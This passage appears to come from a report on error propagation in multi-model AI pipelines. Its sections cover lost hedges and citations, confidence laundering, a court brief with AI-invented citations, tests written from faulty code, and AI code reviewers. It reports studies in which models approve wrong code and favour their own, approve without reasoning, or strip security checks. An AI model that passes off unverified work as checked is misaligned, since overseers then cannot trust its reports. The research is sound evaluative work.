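The largest gain was 36 points, for a chain of three copies of Claude on the code questions. Chains that ended with Gemini had little room to improve there, since they already scored 99.2%. On the logic questions, no chain gained more than four points, and on the exam questions, two chains got slightly worse.

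### Where the gains came from

Barrak concludes that structured handoffs prevent errors from cascading. But the planner's answers also improved, even though it has no earlier stage to inherit errors from. The next table compares each model's accuracy alone and as the planner in a structured chain.

| Model | PythonIO | AGIEval | LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 53.5 → 96.1 | 58.2 → 86.6 | 79.5 → 78.0 |
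| GPT-4o | 69.3 → 89.0 | 43.7 → 59.5 | 67.5 → 71.4 |
| Gemini | 99.2 → 99.2 | 92.4 → 92.7 | 84.5 → 84.8 |

On the code questions, Claude as planner was right 96.1% of the time, and the later stages of the three-Claude chain raised accuracy only to 97.6%. The chain of three GPT-4os finished at 89.0%, the same as GPT-4o's average as planner. In both chains, the better first answer accounts for nearly all of the final accuracy. The new instructions may have encouraged the models to reason or made their answers easier for the software to read, but the experiment did not test these separately.

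In the chains that started with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o, the later models apparently replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Gemini was right on 99.2% of the code questions both alone and as planner, yet the plain versions of these chains scored 71.7%, close to GPT-4o's score alone. With structured handoffs, the same chains reached 98.4% and 99.2%, so here the improvement came from the later stages. Some of it may be due to GPT-4o answering better under the new instructions.

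The exam questions give the clearest evidence of repair. GPT-4o as planner was right 59.5% of the time, and two more turns by the same model raised this to 77.2%. The paper reports that Claude as executor had the highest repair rate, 10.0%, with a harm rate of 0.25%. GPT-4o's repair rate was 5.2% as critic and 2.3% as executor.

These percentages are shares of all questions, including those where the previous answer was already right, so they are much lower than the repair rates defined for the arithmetic of chains, which count only wrong inputs. The paper describes them as totals across all experiments, but they match only the exam questions. Claude was the executor for 789 of those and repaired the answer in 79 (10.0%). If each planner's errors were spread evenly over its chains, Claude received roughly 161 wrong answers and repaired about half of them.

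For all eight chains together, the counts can be worked out exactly:

| Stage | Wrong before | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 | 11 | 287 |
| Critic | 287 | 78 | 19 | 228 |

The last figure agrees with the final accuracies in the paper. Each stage corrected about 27% of the wrong answers it received and spoiled about 1% or less of the right ones. Errors fell from 377 to 228 in 2,104 answers, an amplification factor of 0.60. The multiple-choice format probably helped, since a later model could rework the question from the original text.

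Structured chains cost about two to three times as much as single models and took roughly eight to ten times as long, with typical response times of 20 to 25 seconds instead of about 2. Barrak recommends Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. That chain scored 99.2% and 92.4% on two of the three sets of questions, the same as Gemini alone, and 83.8% on the third, where Gemini alone scored 84.5%.

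## Loss of sources and of stated uncertainty

A handoff can deliver every value in the right format and still lose where a statement came from and how certain it was, both of which a reader needs to judge it. The *provenance* of a statement is the record of its origin and of every change made to it since.

### One sentence through three stages

Suppose the furniture company also uses models to write sales material for height-adjustable desks. A research model writes a short note that cites an invented study by Miller, and three more models work from the note in turn.

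| Text | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research note | "A trial with 40 office workers suggests that adjustable desks may reduce back pain (Miller 2024, p. 12). Some of our customers say they concentrate better." | Nothing yet |
| Summary | "Adjustable desks may reduce back pain and improve concentration (Miller 2024)." | The link between citation and claim, because Miller did not study concentration |
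| Product page | "Research shows that adjustable desks reduce back pain and improve concentration." | The hedge and the citation |
| Email to a customer, signed by a salesperson | "As you may know, adjustable desks reduce back pain and improve concentration." | Any sign that a model wrote it |

The error in the summary is the hardest to notice because the summary still has a citation. A reader who looks up Miller 2024 will find a real study about adjustable desks, and would have to read it to discover that it doesn't mention concentration. A missing citation is easier to spot, and a program can flag it.

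Once the word "may" is gone, later models have no good grounds for restoring it, because the text no longer mentions the small trial that was the reason for it. The salesperson's signature makes matters worse, because a customer might check a claim from a chatbot but accept it from a person who sells desks for a living.

### When two documents agree

Suppose a model also writes a leaflet from the same summary. Later, another model checks the salesperson's email against the company's files. It finds the claim about concentration in both the leaflet and the product page, and accepts it as confirmed. But both documents repeat the same mistake from the summary, so their agreement is false corroboration.

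Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a document would contain it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false. Finding one document that contains the claim raises the probability that it is true to 90%. A second, independent document raises it to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. If the second document copies the first or shares its source, the probability stays at 90%. A checker that mistakes the two for independent sources therefore estimates the risk of error at about 1% when it is 10%.

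People can produce the same effect by hand, like the designer in the study by Pyo and colleagues who copied text between ChatGPT and Gemini. Asking Gemini for evidence helps if it finds its own sources. If it only rephrases ChatGPT's answer, ChatGPT ends up checking a reworded version of its own answer. Models that work separately can also agree on a wrong answer because similar training gives them correlated errors, but then there is no shared document to find.

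### What survives a long chain

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) measured which kinds of information disappear first. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Each later session received only the previous session's message and the same instruction. They ran 100 such chains of 100 handoffs each.

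On average, 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 handoffs. The name of the city survived in every chain. Half of the hedges were gone after one handoff, and half of the quotations and percentages were gone after one to three. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader restored almost none of what had been lost.

The researchers conclude that tentative statements, such as that a budget is "likely to increase", can turn into plain assertions. However, the article contained only two hedges, and the opinions they tracked disappeared as fast as the hedges did. Some hedges probably disappeared along with the statements they qualified, which loses information but does not exaggerate anything.

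In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara tested certainty directly by writing ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale from 0 (very hedged) to 10 (absolutely certain), the versions initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 handoffs, they all scored close to 4.4. The cautious versions had gained up to 1.8 points, and the assertive ones had lost up to 2.6.

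This chain made speculation and well-supported findings sound alike, rather than simply inflating confidence, so a reader at the end could no longer tell them apart by their wording. A third text attributed three views on data privacy to different observers, and on average fewer than one of the three views survived.

In each experiment, the researchers also showed about 200 people original texts and texts from the end of the chains. Readers rated the processed texts as more credible and polished but remembered fewer facts from them. Few real chains have 100 stages, and these results come from one model, under an instruction likely to make it shorten the text. But with a half-life of one handoff, most hedges would be lost in a chain of only three or four stages.

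### False citations in a court brief

The lawsuit *Lacey v. State Farm* shows how sources can go unchecked when the people in a chain trust each other. The 2025 sanctions order, from a federal court in California, comes with sworn statements by the lawyers. The law firms Ellis George and K&L Gates represented Jackie Lacey against the insurer State Farm. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed as special master, was handling a dispute over which internal documents the insurer could withhold.

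A partner at Ellis George, busy with another trial, used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline for a brief. The partner emailed it to K&L Gates on 9 April 2025 without mentioning AI. The K&L Gates lawyers did not ask whether AI had been used, and said they used none themselves. By this account, models contributed only to the outline, and all the later handoffs were between people.

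| Person | Work on the brief | What this person assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Partner at Ellis George | Wrote the outline and approved the revised draft | Someone had checked all the citations before filing |
| Associate at K&L Gates | Wrote the draft and checked the cases found in their own research | The citations in the outline had already been checked |
| Partner at K&L Gates | Commented on the general argument | The final preparation would include a citation check |

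The associate had once worked at Ellis George and relied on the firm's high standards, in effect accepting its reputation in place of a source.

The firms filed the brief on 14 April. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Other citations attributed made-up quotations to real cases. One of these quotations strongly supported Lacey's position, and anyone who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

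Wilner could not verify two of the citations and emailed the lawyers that afternoon. About two hours later, they submitted a new version that corrected those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. One of the two had cited an invented case to support a statement about how California courts treat insurers. The lawyers kept the statement and cited an Arizona Supreme Court decision instead.

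Wilner did not learn that AI had been involved until after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves. According to the order, the false authorities at first persuaded, or at least intrigued, Wilner and nearly ended up in a judicial order. Wilner struck the briefs, refused Lacey's request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 covered the special master's fees and $5,000 went towards the other side's legal costs. Wilner imposed no penalty on the individual lawyers.

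Even after this inquiry, the outline's author could not tell whether the errors came from false information returned by one of the tools or from mistakes in copying out the notes.

### Why the next model does not receive the doubt

The lawyers could have asked each other about their sources. A model in a chain usually has only the text, and the text contains the decision without the alternatives. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, illustrate this with an agent that must choose one of three search queries:

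| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear decision | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Query 1 |
| Narrow decision | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | Query 1 |

The search engine receives the same query in both cases. *Entropy*, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the options, is 0.33 bits for the clear decision and 1.58 bits for the close one, near the maximum of 1.585 for three options. After the handoff it is zero for both, because only one option is left. Similarly, the speech model's output of "fifty" did not show that the decision had been close.

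Shi and colleagues call the result *confidence laundering*, because a shaky decision ends up looking reliable. Structured formats can add to the problem, because a number in a valid JSON field looks verified. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of research on uncertainty in language models, similarly warns that an agent may treat uncertain information from another agent as fact.

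Measuring uncertainty at the end of a chain may not show how uncertain the model that produced the answer was. *Lost in Communication* (2026) tested this with two agents, one that answered a question and an orchestrator that relayed the answer. The study applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three open models and tasks that involved factual knowledge, estimating quantities and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the answering agent's, even when the relayed content was fixed.

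A likely reason is that such measures reflect a model's uncertainty about its own output. A model passing on an order for fifty desks can assign a probability near 1 to the word "fifty" even when the speech model's uncertainty about it was high. Low uncertainty at the last stage may therefore show only that the text was easy to copy.

### Passing on a confidence estimate

Having each model state how confident it is may not solve the problem, because the stated figure can be wrong. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate whether they would succeed at a task. Agents based on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average but succeeded in 35% of cases. Passing on such a figure could lead the next model to rely on a result more than it would with no figure.

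Software can correct a model's overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with how often it was right, which is called *calibration*. If answers that a model rated 80% certain were right only half the time, the software passes on 50% instead of 80%. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) tested this with pairs of models that solved mazes together. Exchanging probabilities for the possible moves worked better than exchanging only the proposed move, and correcting the probabilities that models stated in words raised the success rate. Calibration is easier for a maze than for a summary of a sales call, because a maze has few possible moves and a clear result.

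A single number also leaves out the reason for the doubt, and the right response depends on the reason. The furniture company should ask the customer about the quantity if the recording was noisy, but asking won't help if the price list was out of date. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that a handoff should pass on the kind of uncertainty as well as its degree.

Researchers compared several ways for a model to pass on its uncertainty along with its answer. A small Qwen model used web search to answer questions that require several facts, 20 times per question. The researchers counted a question as uncertain if the answers differed widely in meaning. They then tested how well a separate classifier could identify the uncertain questions from what the model passed on. The classifier did best when the answer came with some of the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model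 computes while producing text. It did worse when the answer came alone, with a confidence score, or with a description of the doubt in words.

However, internal activations are of little use in most mixed chains, because vendors of closed models generally do not release them and one model cannot readily interpret another's. The experiment also tested only whether the classifier could detect doubt, not whether a chain would make fewer mistakes. In a separate comparison of several models, Shi and colleagues found that giving the later model some signal of uncertainty consistently reduced its overconfidence, so even a simple score or sentence may be worth passing on. Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang had earlier tried both methods in *DebUnc*, with agents that debate an answer. They either wrote each agent's measured confidence into the text or used it to adjust how heavily the other agents' attention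 weighted its words.

Evidence may be more useful than a confidence estimate. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), agents reported to an orchestrator in three parts: their progress and doubts, a request, and the tool results that supported the report. Removing any one part lowered the success rate on GAIA2, a set of agent tasks, and removing the tool results lowered it most. Each version's result averages only two runs, so the ranking of the parts is less certain than the overall benefit of including them.

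### How to keep provenance

Developers can keep provenance at several levels, from a single claim to a whole file.

| Record | What it contains | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim identifier | A label that stays with one statement through every stage | A model merges two statements or changes one and keeps the old label |
| Source pointer | The document, page and exact wording behind a claim | Someone changes or moves the document |
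| Run log | Each stage's input, instruction, output, model version and time | The text leaves the system, or an outside vendor runs a stage without sharing its log |
| W3C PROV | Which item came from which, by what process and under whose responsibility | A stage records nothing, or the record treats a long document as a single item |
| Content Credentials | A signed history of a file | Someone copies the text or takes a screenshot, or a website strips the data |

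The record for the claim about back pain could look like this: `{"id": "C17", "claim": "Adjustable desks may reduce back pain", "source": "Miller 2024, p. 12", "quote": "...", "basis": "one trial, 40 people"}`. The claim about concentration would have its own label and cite customer comments. If the summarising model has to attach a label to every statement, a program can reject any sentence without one.

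The program can also search the source for the quoted words. This check would have exposed the false quotation attributed to a real case in *Lacey*, if the program had the text of the decision. The search cannot show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim. A person or another model has to judge that, and a model can make its own mistakes.

A run log shows what text a stage received, but not which part of it led to the output. If the model that wrote the offer received both the transcript and the summary, the log does not show which one the quantity came from. Logs also contain everything the customer said, so privacy rules may require the company to delete them before anyone notices a mistake.

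The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard for describing provenance, in 2013. It distinguishes three types of things: *entities*, such as a recording or an offer; *activities*, such as transcribing; and *agents*, which are people, organisations or software that bear responsibility. Named relations connect them. In the furniture company's chain, the transcription *used* the recording, the transcript *wasGeneratedBy* the transcription, and the summary *wasDerivedFrom* the transcript.

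These links can uncover false corroboration. A program that follows them back from the product page and the leaflet reaches the same summary both times, so it can count the two documents as one source. But PROV only supplies the vocabulary. Each stage's software has to write the record, and the standard doesn't guarantee that the record is true.

Content Credentials are a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A program attaches a record to a file. The record can include the software that made the file, later edits and other files that went into it. A digital signature covers both the record and a fingerprint of the content, so other software can detect changes to either. The signature shows who vouched for the file but does not make its contents correct, so a signed brochure could still contain the false claim about concentration.

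When a person copies plain text, the identifiers, logs and signatures normally stay behind. In *Lacey*, Ellis George emailed the outline to K&L Gates, where the associate would not have seen even a perfect log kept at Ellis George. Provenance that has to survive copying needs to be in the text itself, such as a line at the top reading "AI-assisted research, citations unchecked". A person may delete that line, but will at least have seen it.

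A warning may affect a model less than it would a person. Gong and colleagues found that labelling a draft as unverified did not stop the next model from following it. It is safer for the software to act on the label, for instance by holding back every claim marked as unchecked until it is checked.

### Finding the stage that failed

When a chain gives a wrong result, someone has to work out which stage to fix. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. Finding the agent at fault is easier than finding the step, because one agent may act many times in a run.

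*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a multi-agent system's failure to its source. Its failure records come from 127 systems, some designed by people and others generated by an algorithm, and are labeled with the responsible agent and step. In the original tests, the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

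Since then, models built specially for the task have done better than general language models that simply read the log:

- *StepFinder* (2026) reports a gain of 9.52% over the best such language-model method on the algorithm-generated systems, and of more than 200% over the same kind of method on the more complex hand-crafted ones. A gain of that size can still leave a low score if the starting point was low. The program also ranks the suspicious steps, so a developer can inspect the top few instead of the whole log.
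- *ASCon* (2026) reached average accuracies of 81.58% for the agent and 63.90% for the step. These figures come from a different collection of failures, so they do not show how far scores on Who&When have risen since 2025. Even here, the program picked the wrong step more than a third of the time.

The faulty step can be hard to find, partly because a log may not contain the evidence. If the furniture company's log holds only text, it may not show that the error came from the transcription. The error is much easier to trace if the log includes the recording or the speech model's probabilities for "fifteen" and "fifty".

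A developer who suspects that a stage introduced an error can correct that stage's output and rerun the later stages. If the final result is then right, the error probably came from that stage or an earlier one. The developer can find where it began by repeating the test one stage further back each time. Each correction needs several reruns because a model may produce a different answer by chance. The reruns are possible only if the log has kept the inputs and the vendor still offers the same version of the model.

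## Code passed from planning to writing, testing and review

Software teams can divide programming among models, so that one writes a specification, a second writes the code, a third writes the tests and a fourth reviews the work. Unlike a summary or an offer, code can be run, which exposes many errors that a reader would miss, though code that runs without errors can still do the wrong thing.

### One wrong requirement

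Suppose the furniture company wants its web shop to accept €500 vouchers. A manager asks for the voucher to be subtracted after 19% sales tax is added. The model that writes the specification puts the subtraction before the tax, and the later models receive only the specification and each other's work.

| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Specification | "Subtract the voucher from the price, then add 19% tax." |
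| Code | `total = (price - voucher) * 1.19` |
| Test | For a price of €6,000 and a voucher of €500, the total must be €6,545 |
| Review | "The code follows the specification and all tests pass. Approved." |

The correct total is €6,000 × 1.19 − €500, or €6,640, so the company loses €95 on this order. The code, the test and the review all follow the specification, so the test passes and makes the wrong total look correct. A test with a percentage discount wouldn't catch the mistake either, because 10% off gives €6,426 whether the code applies the discount before or after tax.

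*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure, in which two pieces of work based on the same misunderstanding fail on the same inputs. Having another agent write the tests helps only if that agent does not pick up the misunderstanding, which it could do by reading the first agent's code or explanations. Here, the test writer picks it up from the specification.

Specifications are more often vague or incomplete than wrong. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent explored an existing program and described its behaviour, and another wrote a new program from the description. The description was wrong in 4% of the failures, left out the relevant feature in 10% and was too imprecise in 26%. In another 52%, the description was right but the code did not follow it. However, the first agent had a working program to try out. A model that specifies a new voucher system has only the manager's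 request.

### What running the code reveals

The voucher code could contain several other mistakes, and some are much easier to find than others.

| Mistake | What happens |
|---|---|
| The code calls a function that does not exist | The program crashes when it reaches that line |
| The code subtracts the text "€500" from a number | Python stops with a type error. In many other languages, the compiler, which translates code for the machine, rejects it before it runs |
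| The code subtracts the voucher before adding tax | The program runs normally, and only a test with the correct total fails |
| The specification has no rule for vouchers worth more than the order | The program runs normally until a customer enters one, then calculates a negative total |
| The shop accepts the voucher's value from the customer's browser | The program runs normally, but an attacker can change €500 to €5,000 |

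Someone has to think of the right test to expose the last three. For the tax error, the test could use an old invoice for €6,640 that an accountant has checked, because its total comes from outside the chain.

*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studied models that learn from running their own code. Running code reliably shows what the code does, but not what the specification means. In all 1,302 audited tasks of one type, the model's misreading of the specification had carried over into its code, so running the code could not correct the misreading.

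Faulty logic is also common. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) followed Claude Opus 4.6 through successive stages of software projects and traced about 57% of the events in the resulting chains of errors to faulty logic. Some of these logic errors were visible because they prevented later tests from running.

### Tests written from faulty code

Developers often have a model write code and then ask the same model to test it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this order affects the tests. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each Python task in three public collections. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong results, dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and for each task chose the one with the least obvious error. The models then wrote tests, which counted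 as finding the error if they failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

Tests written after the faulty code in the same conversation found about 14% of the errors, compared with 25% for tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone. Adding the faulty code to the description lowered detection by 13 percentage points on average, to nearly the same level as with the code alone. Once the models saw the code, they apparently relied on it more than on the description. Asking them to reason step by step or check their own tests did not bring detection back up to the level reached with the description alone.

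The tests often triggered the error but expected the wrong result. In most conditions they ran more than 95% of the code's lines, so a developer who checked only this share, called *coverage*, would have seen nothing unusual. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites* (2026) similarly found that coverage is a weak indicator of whether tests written from faulty code will catch the bug.

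Real bugs show the same pattern. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had 11 models, mostly from 2025, write tests for 318 faulty methods (small units of code) from Java projects. One method wrongly reported that identical pieces of text were unequal when they were stored in different ways. A model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it.

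The researchers then had the models describe what each faulty method was meant to do, and used the description with or without the code. The table shows averages across models.

| What the test writer received | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that caught the bug | Methods with a caught bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.8% | 3.0% | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 3.8% | 3.2% | 52 |
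| Description only | 2.7% | 4.5% | 73 |
| Description written after a search for errors | 1.9% | 5.0% | 87 |

Adding a description to the faulty code hardly helped, but replacing the code with the description did. With the corrected code as input, 8.5% of the tests caught the bug and 0.5% confirmed it, though a developer who had that code would not need the tests. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from correct code also tended to write the most bug-confirming tests from faulty code, so using a more capable model does not solve the problem by itself.

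The descriptions worked because a model can often guess a method's purpose from its name and the code around it. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the correct behaviour in 62% of cases and repeated the bug in 15%. It would have less information about the voucher, because a name like "calculate total" doesn't show whether to apply the tax or the voucher first. The task descriptions that Konstantinou and colleagues used were also correct, but if the furniture company's test writer works only from the wrong specification, its tests will still check for €6,545.

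### Does the tester have to be a different model?

A model may repeat its own misunderstanding in its tests even when it writes them without seeing the code. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analysed engineering programs that had failed an outside evaluation despite the model's own checks. In 28.5% of cases, the program and the model's reference calculations shared an untested assumption or an error. For example, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property in both its program and its expected results. The program passed Kimi K3's tests but failed four of the five outside checks.

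*Accepted but Wrong* (2026), a study of repairs to programs after a change in software they depended on, concludes that a test writer's ability probably matters more than its independence from the model that wrote the repair. On 23 tasks, tests written by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 13.2% of its own wrong repairs, compared with 2.6% for tests from a separate writer. But when the researchers paired every model family's tests with every family's repairs, tests from the same family let through 16.1% of wrong repairs on average, and tests from other families let through 18.7%.

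Konstantinou and colleagues also improved the tests by starting a new conversation with the same model. It therefore seems more important for a developer to use a capable model to write the tests, and to keep the code out of its input, than to buy a second vendor's model. This evidence comes mainly from short programs, and none of these measures corrects a wrong specification.

### AI reviewers for AI-written code

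Teams add AI reviewers partly because people can't keep up. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers, in which the time to review each proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. It also cites a study of 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor. The projects added 281% more lines of code in the first month, but this gain faded after two months. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), research on Cursor found that the increases in code complexity and in warnings from analysis software outlasted the gain in speed.

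On GitHub, a website where developers share code, a proposed change is called a *pull request*. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites a study in which 45.1% of the accepted pull requests written with Claude Code had needed further changes. None of these figures is specific to companies where AI writes most of the code, and longer reviews do not necessarily mean more defects.

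Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified 2.8 million pull requests made by AI agents between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI product had reviewed at least 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. In 208,145 cases, the reviewer was the same product that had written the code, though it may have used a different model. The study counted reviews but did not measure whether they were right.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested how well ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could judge whether AI-written code was correct. Each model reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half were wrong, and each of these was matched with a correct piece written by the same model for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, but their verdicts were right only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

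Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were stricter, but they also rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. Although none of the ten was a good reviewer, a furniture company that uses GPT-6 Astra to write its voucher code would therefore do better to have a different model review it.

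Shen and colleagues obtained somewhat better results when they asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All 90 had passed Django's usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At its highest tested effort setting, Opus accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes (45%) and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones.

Approval from such a reviewer is weak evidence that a change is correct. If one in six changes is wrong, 83% are correct before review, and 91% of those Opus accepts are correct. A rejection is more informative, since about two in three rejected changes would be wrong. At the low effort setting, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong changes, and in some of these reviews it approved the code without reasoning.

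For 32 of the 55 changes counted as wrong, the stricter test may have required something the original request did not, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them. Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, which makes software that has an AI review each change.

### Building on a mistake that nobody noticed

Cuadron and Gupta also studied what happens when work continues after an error. From the histories of 140 Python projects, they built 280 chains of 20 requests, such as adding a function or changing how one behaves. An agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never learned the results.

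On average, the ten agents completed 95% of the requests when they started from code that had passed the tests, but they finished only 51% of the chains with everything working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 did worst with 39%.

The product rule predicts that 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the chains will finish without a failure, and the measured figure was 39%. The share that worked at the end was higher because agents repaired some errors along the way, but only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

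Errors also made later work harder. GPT-6 Astra completed 94% of requests when no earlier request was still failing, 89% with one such failure, 78% with two and 69% with three or more. Part of this decline is because difficult requests tend to follow each other. To allow for that, the researchers gave the agents the same requests on the original developers' code, where the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with an undetected mistake.

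As long as the underlying code had passed the tests, it made little difference whether a person or a model had written it (at most four points for any model). So the damage came from unnoticed mistakes rather than from the use of AI-written code. The projects were mostly small, and models wrote the requests from the developers' tests, so the percentages may differ in large commercial systems.

### Security flaws from repeated revision

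Asking a model to improve code can add flaws to it. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten short programs in C and Java in which security tools and experts had found no flaws. They had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row, with no human corrections or test results between rounds. They ran four such series on each program, requesting more speed in one, more features in another, better security in a third and just "better" code in the fourth.

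The first versions averaged 2.1 security flaws, and the last three averaged 6.2. The researchers also report 37.6% more critical flaws after five rounds. The original programs had no known flaws, and the researchers do not say what they compared this figure with. Requests for features produced 158 distinct flaws, and requests for speed produced 124. In one program, the model removed a check on memory limits to make the code faster. Requests for better security still added 38 flaws, often because the model replaced a standard encryption function with its own.

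*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), which also used GPT-4o, found that security got worse in 28.6% of revision series even when the instructions stressed security.

Repeated revision can improve code when the model receives results from a checking program. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write configuration files for cloud services and revise them up to five times. After each round, software reported which security rules the files broke. Across 5,968 series of revisions, the share of rules that the files passed rose from 73% to about 83%.

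Some revisions still broke a rule that the previous version had passed. This happened in 13.8% of the series, or 3.3% counting only cases where every part of the file that had met the rule then failed it. Later rounds fixed more than a third of the broken rules. But the software measured success by the same rules it reported to the models, so the study does not show whether the models introduced flaws that the rules don't cover.

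All three experiments used models from 2024, so their rates probably do not apply to current ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared 32 models across three successive releases in each of seven families. Newer models wrote safer code overall, but every family still produced code that worked but was insecure. The newest closed models did worse than earlier ones on some kinds of memory and number errors. The study did not test repeated revision, so it does not show how many security flaws current models would add over ten rounds.

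### Why code is easier to correct than text

Most text has no equivalent of a compiler or a test. A compiler rejects a type error at once, but no program can reject a summary for leaving out the fifteen employees. Developers can also rerun a test after every change. Such checks may also help in training, and Laban and colleagues give this as the reason Python survived repeated editing better than other documents.

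Code projects also keep a version history, which records every change and lets developers restore any earlier state. If a test passed twenty versions ago and fails today, a developer can run it on the version halfway between, keep halving the range, and find the change that caused the failure in about five runs. In a chain of text models, each step of this search needs several reruns.

Models can also write useful tests. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model given relevant project material wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing human-written tests caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the model because the study was about testing at the time of a bug fix, and the human tests were general-purpose.

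Even a very simple signal helps. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents after each failed request only that verification had failed, and gave them one attempt at a repair, the share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. After a successful repair, the agents did as well on the next request as if they had never made the mistake. Restarting without the message did not help. In experiments with two of the models, telling the agents once which tests had failed worked about as well as repeating the bare message for three rounds. In some chains, the repairs also broke working code.

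These signals can't correct the voucher error until someone supplies the right total. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an error in a specification carries over to every program generated from it, and recommends that people review the specification instead of every line of code. The manager could have spotted the wrong order of tax and voucher in a single sentence, but real specifications are longer. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed developers' online discussions. Developers who wrote specifications for their agents reported more reliable results, but also more time spent on planning and review.

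## How the arrangement of agents changes the spread of errors

In the furniture company's chain, each model passes its output to one other model. Developers can also run several agents in parallel, have one direct the others, or have them discuss an answer. The arrangement determines which agents receive a faulty output and whether any of them can detect the fault.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a city sends the company a sixty-page request for bids to furnish its new town hall. Three agents prepare the bid, and one of them misreads the delivery date as 1 May instead of 1 March.

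| Arrangement | How the work moves | Where an agent can catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Each agent passes its output to the next | At any later stage that has the original request or a contradicting clue |
| Independent workers | Each agent works alone, and a program or model merges the results | Only at the merge, and only if it compares the results |
| Orchestrator with workers | One agent assigns the parts, reads the reports and can send work back | When the orchestrator reads the report |
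| Debate | All agents read each other's answers and revise their own | In every round, by any of the others |

When agents work in a line, each later agent may correct the date or add its own mistake, so the product rule gives only a first estimate. When agents work independently, the result depends on how the developer divides the task. If all three read the whole request and only two report 1 March, comparing their answers reveals the disagreement. If one handles dates, another prices and the third the choice of furniture, no two agents answer the same question, so their answers can't be checked against each other.

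An orchestrator can check a worker's date by asking for the passage that states it. But if the orchestrator puts the wrong date, 1 May, into its instructions, all the workers receive it, and they usually can't see the whole task. In a debate, two agents may correct the third, or two wrong agents may talk the third out of the right answer, as happened to many of the models that Qu, Fu and Hu tested. If the original request contains the wrong date, every agent reads the same error, which Yu and colleagues found far more damaging than an error that only one agent sees.

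### The same tasks with different teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with each of these arrangements except the line. Its 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, drawn from nine models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks that require agents to act in several steps.

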